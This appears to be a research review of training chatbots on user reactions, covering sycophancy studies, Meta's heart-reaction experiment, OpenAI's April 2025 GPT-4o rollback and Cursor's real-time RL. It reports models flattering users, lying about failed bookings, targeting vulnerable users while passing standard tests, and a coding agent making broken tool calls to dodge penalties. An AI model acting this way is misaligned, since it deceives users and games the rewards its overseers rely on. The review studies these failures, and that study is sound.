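Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Some participants got a model that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that did not. People who got the endorsing model rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A reward based on their approval would have favoured the endorsing model.

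The study measured what participants intended to do, not what they later did, and some may have been right not to apologise. A companion experiment avoided the latter problem by using written scenarios in which online readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Its effects were larger, with a 28% drop in willingness to make amends. Cheng and colleagues published the work, which included three experiments and 2,405 participants in total, in *Science* in 2026.

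In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values, for example by scripting their messages to a partner. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

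When a conversation contained signs that the harm had occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. The share of thumbs up was well below average if users had acted on the chatbot's judgements or scripts, often with regret, but still above average if they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Users can therefore give a thumbs down for a harm they have noticed, but someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to give one.

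The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic also cautions that people who leave feedback may not be typical users and that they tend to rate conversations that seem very good or very bad.

### Meta's live test

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on the heart classifier. All three used weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They used best-of-four selection instead of PPO, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the heart reward would have under PPO. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

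| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average classifier score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

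Hearts remained rare even with the 28% gain, at about 1,280 per million prompts instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one user can send many prompts and tap many hearts. Allowing for this would probably widen the intervals, and the smaller gain might then be indistinguishable from zero.

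Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% at the lower heart weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages mean little, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, but the differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the scores are log-odds, the gap of 0.07 at the lower weight means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and the gap of 0.25 at the higher weight means they would prefer it about 56% of the time.

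The most visible change was that responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear.

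In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If that also held in the live test, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must then have come from something else, and Han and colleagues think the warmer tone contributed.

Meta divided hearts by prompts, so a chatbot could also have raised the rate by ending conversations early, without pleasing anyone more. If a satisfied user taps one heart at the end of a conversation, shortening the conversation from ten prompts to eight raises hearts per prompt by 25%. Counting hearts per user as well would show whether this happened.

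The classifier was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Meta tried removing examples of penalised refusals from the training data, but this helped only slightly, so the team relied on the safety reward to compensate. Han and colleagues concluded that the heart classifier was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### The case for using reactions

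User reactions cost a developer almost nothing to collect, and they come from people using the chatbot for their own purposes. Paid annotators follow the developer's guidelines, which may not match what users want. A widely used chatbot also receives enough reactions to cover uses that its developer never thought to include in an annotation project.

Meta's classifier was good at predicting how users would react to a model overall. The researchers took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. The classifier's average scores for the versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's live tests. Before releasing a new model, a developer can use such a classifier to estimate whether users will react better or worse to it.

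The forecasts were also reasonable for the two models trained on the classifier. Their average scores were 18% and 33% above the baseline's, while the rate of heart reactions in live use rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both forecasts were too high but within the confidence intervals.

Predicting reactions to single responses is harder. Given one message with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But such messages usually come from different conversations, and a user who has just thanked the chatbot may be likely to tap a heart whatever it replies. Part of the classifier's accuracy may therefore come from differences between conversations rather than between responses. Meta's test with annotators' labels did not cover this problem.

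Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. A new user whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the increase was 5%, while a higher share of thumbs down was associated with 7% lower odds. The researchers adjusted for some differences in first-day use, but these are still correlations. People who already like the chatbot may both tap more hearts and come back more often.

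Han and colleagues also suggest using the classifier to block releases that would reduce heart reactions, alongside checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Those other checks matter most when the classifier is also a training reward, because a model that has learned to raise the classifier's score, even by saying goodbye, will usually pass a test based on that score.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

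OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

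OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It is less certain why the update failed. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift.

That explanation is plausible, because adding a signal to a weighted sum reduces the influence of the others unless the developer rescales them. But OpenAI didn't publish the weights, the scaling or the reinforcement learning algorithm. It also didn't publish a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the reward caused.

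OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also lists thumbs among the signals OpenAI already used to shape its models. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI had used thumbs in some other way before making them a separate reward.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the sycophancy to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. But they also report that the March version, which OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The thumbs reward may therefore have worsened an existing problem.

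### When the test rewards the same thing

OpenAI tested the update on users before releasing it. In an A/B test, a small group used the new model while the company compared their thumbs, their choices between pairs of responses and their patterns of use with those of other users. The results looked good. But if a model earns more thumbs up by flattering people, a test based on thumbs will count the flattery as an improvement, just as training on thumbs does.

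OpenAI did not test for sycophancy specifically before release, and the results of its general behaviour tests looked fine. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in the A/B test had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

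OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if the company measured whether the chatbot's advice had worked, but counting returning users may not be enough. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI later withdrew. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also said they were more willing to return to the model that endorsed them.

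The conflict came back with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model was less validating and better at recognising users in distress, but some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

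### How much sycophancy comes from users

The evidence is mixed on whether users prefer answers that agree with them. If they always did, any reward based on their judgements would teach flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade how much responses agreed with the user in three collections of human comparisons. One collection came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers. Users there chose the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of votes and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the remaining votes, the two answers agreed with the user equally.

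Agreement is often appropriate, because users are often right. The gap was 14.2 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a personal conflict, where flattery can do the most damage. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the corresponding gap was −2.3 points, so those annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. The votes are comparisons, not thumbs, but they suggest that the choice of judges matters a great deal.

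Models can also become sycophantic before any preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Much of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of family and measure, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

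These models were trained on comparisons with DPO or a related method, so the study doesn't show that a thumbs reward is harmless. If a model flatters people before training on thumbs begins, users have many flattering responses to approve of, and the reward can easily increase the flattery.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar difference between raw thumbs and an ordinary reward model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit the harmful patterns they had studied, and sampled 32 responses to each from a Claude model. They then picked the best response to each prompt using a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This barely changed the share of harmful responses, so the reward model neither strongly favored nor discouraged them. The prompts were artificial and the AI grader made mistakes, so the study could have missed small effects.

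Memory may be another cause of sycophancy. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a general effect in a test of 14 models, where placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot on real users to see how harmful it becomes, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They converted the simulated users' approval into thumbs up and thumbs down, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the thumbs with KTO, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

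The study covered four situations, in each of which harmful behaviour could earn approval.

| Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage the user |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
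| A user asks about politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of these situations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

In a second experiment on the therapy-like chats, only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice, because treating the two groups differently earns the most approval. If 98 of 100 users approve only of caution and two approve only of encouragement, cautious advice for everyone earns 98 thumbs up and encouragement for everyone earns two, but a model that can tell the users apart earns 100. The researchers had included hints about personality in the users' background information, though the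 result did not depend on telling the model that some users were gullible.

Paid annotation mostly avoids this risk because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, whereas a conversation can reveal a lot about the user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing annotators' judgements of helpful and safe behaviour into the training data had little effect on the harmful encouragement, even when those judgements made up 75% of the data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

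Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded such behaviour, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding the annotators' judgements even improved some test scores without removing the harmful behaviour. A developer would need to test the model on conversations like those it trained on, including ones with vulnerable users.

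Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to approve of harm. They acknowledge that the feedback is unrealistic in some situations, particularly the one in which users enjoy the harmful activity and then rate the chatbot more highly. The study therefore shows what training can do if some users reward harm, but not how many real users would. The researchers used KTO to train the chatbots, but they expect any method that optimises the same feedback well to have the same problem.

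### Learning from what users do next

A developer can also train a model on what users do with a response, not just on how they rate it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding agent on users' responses to its work. The company can release a new version about every five hours, after checking it on a set of standard tests. In live tests, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor gives no margins of error for these gains. Still, an edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence of usefulness than a rating given before running the code.

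The agent learned to exploit this reward too. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

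Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice when the agent fails them. The argument is good for code, which often fails visibly, but weaker for personal advice, since the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving thumbs up.
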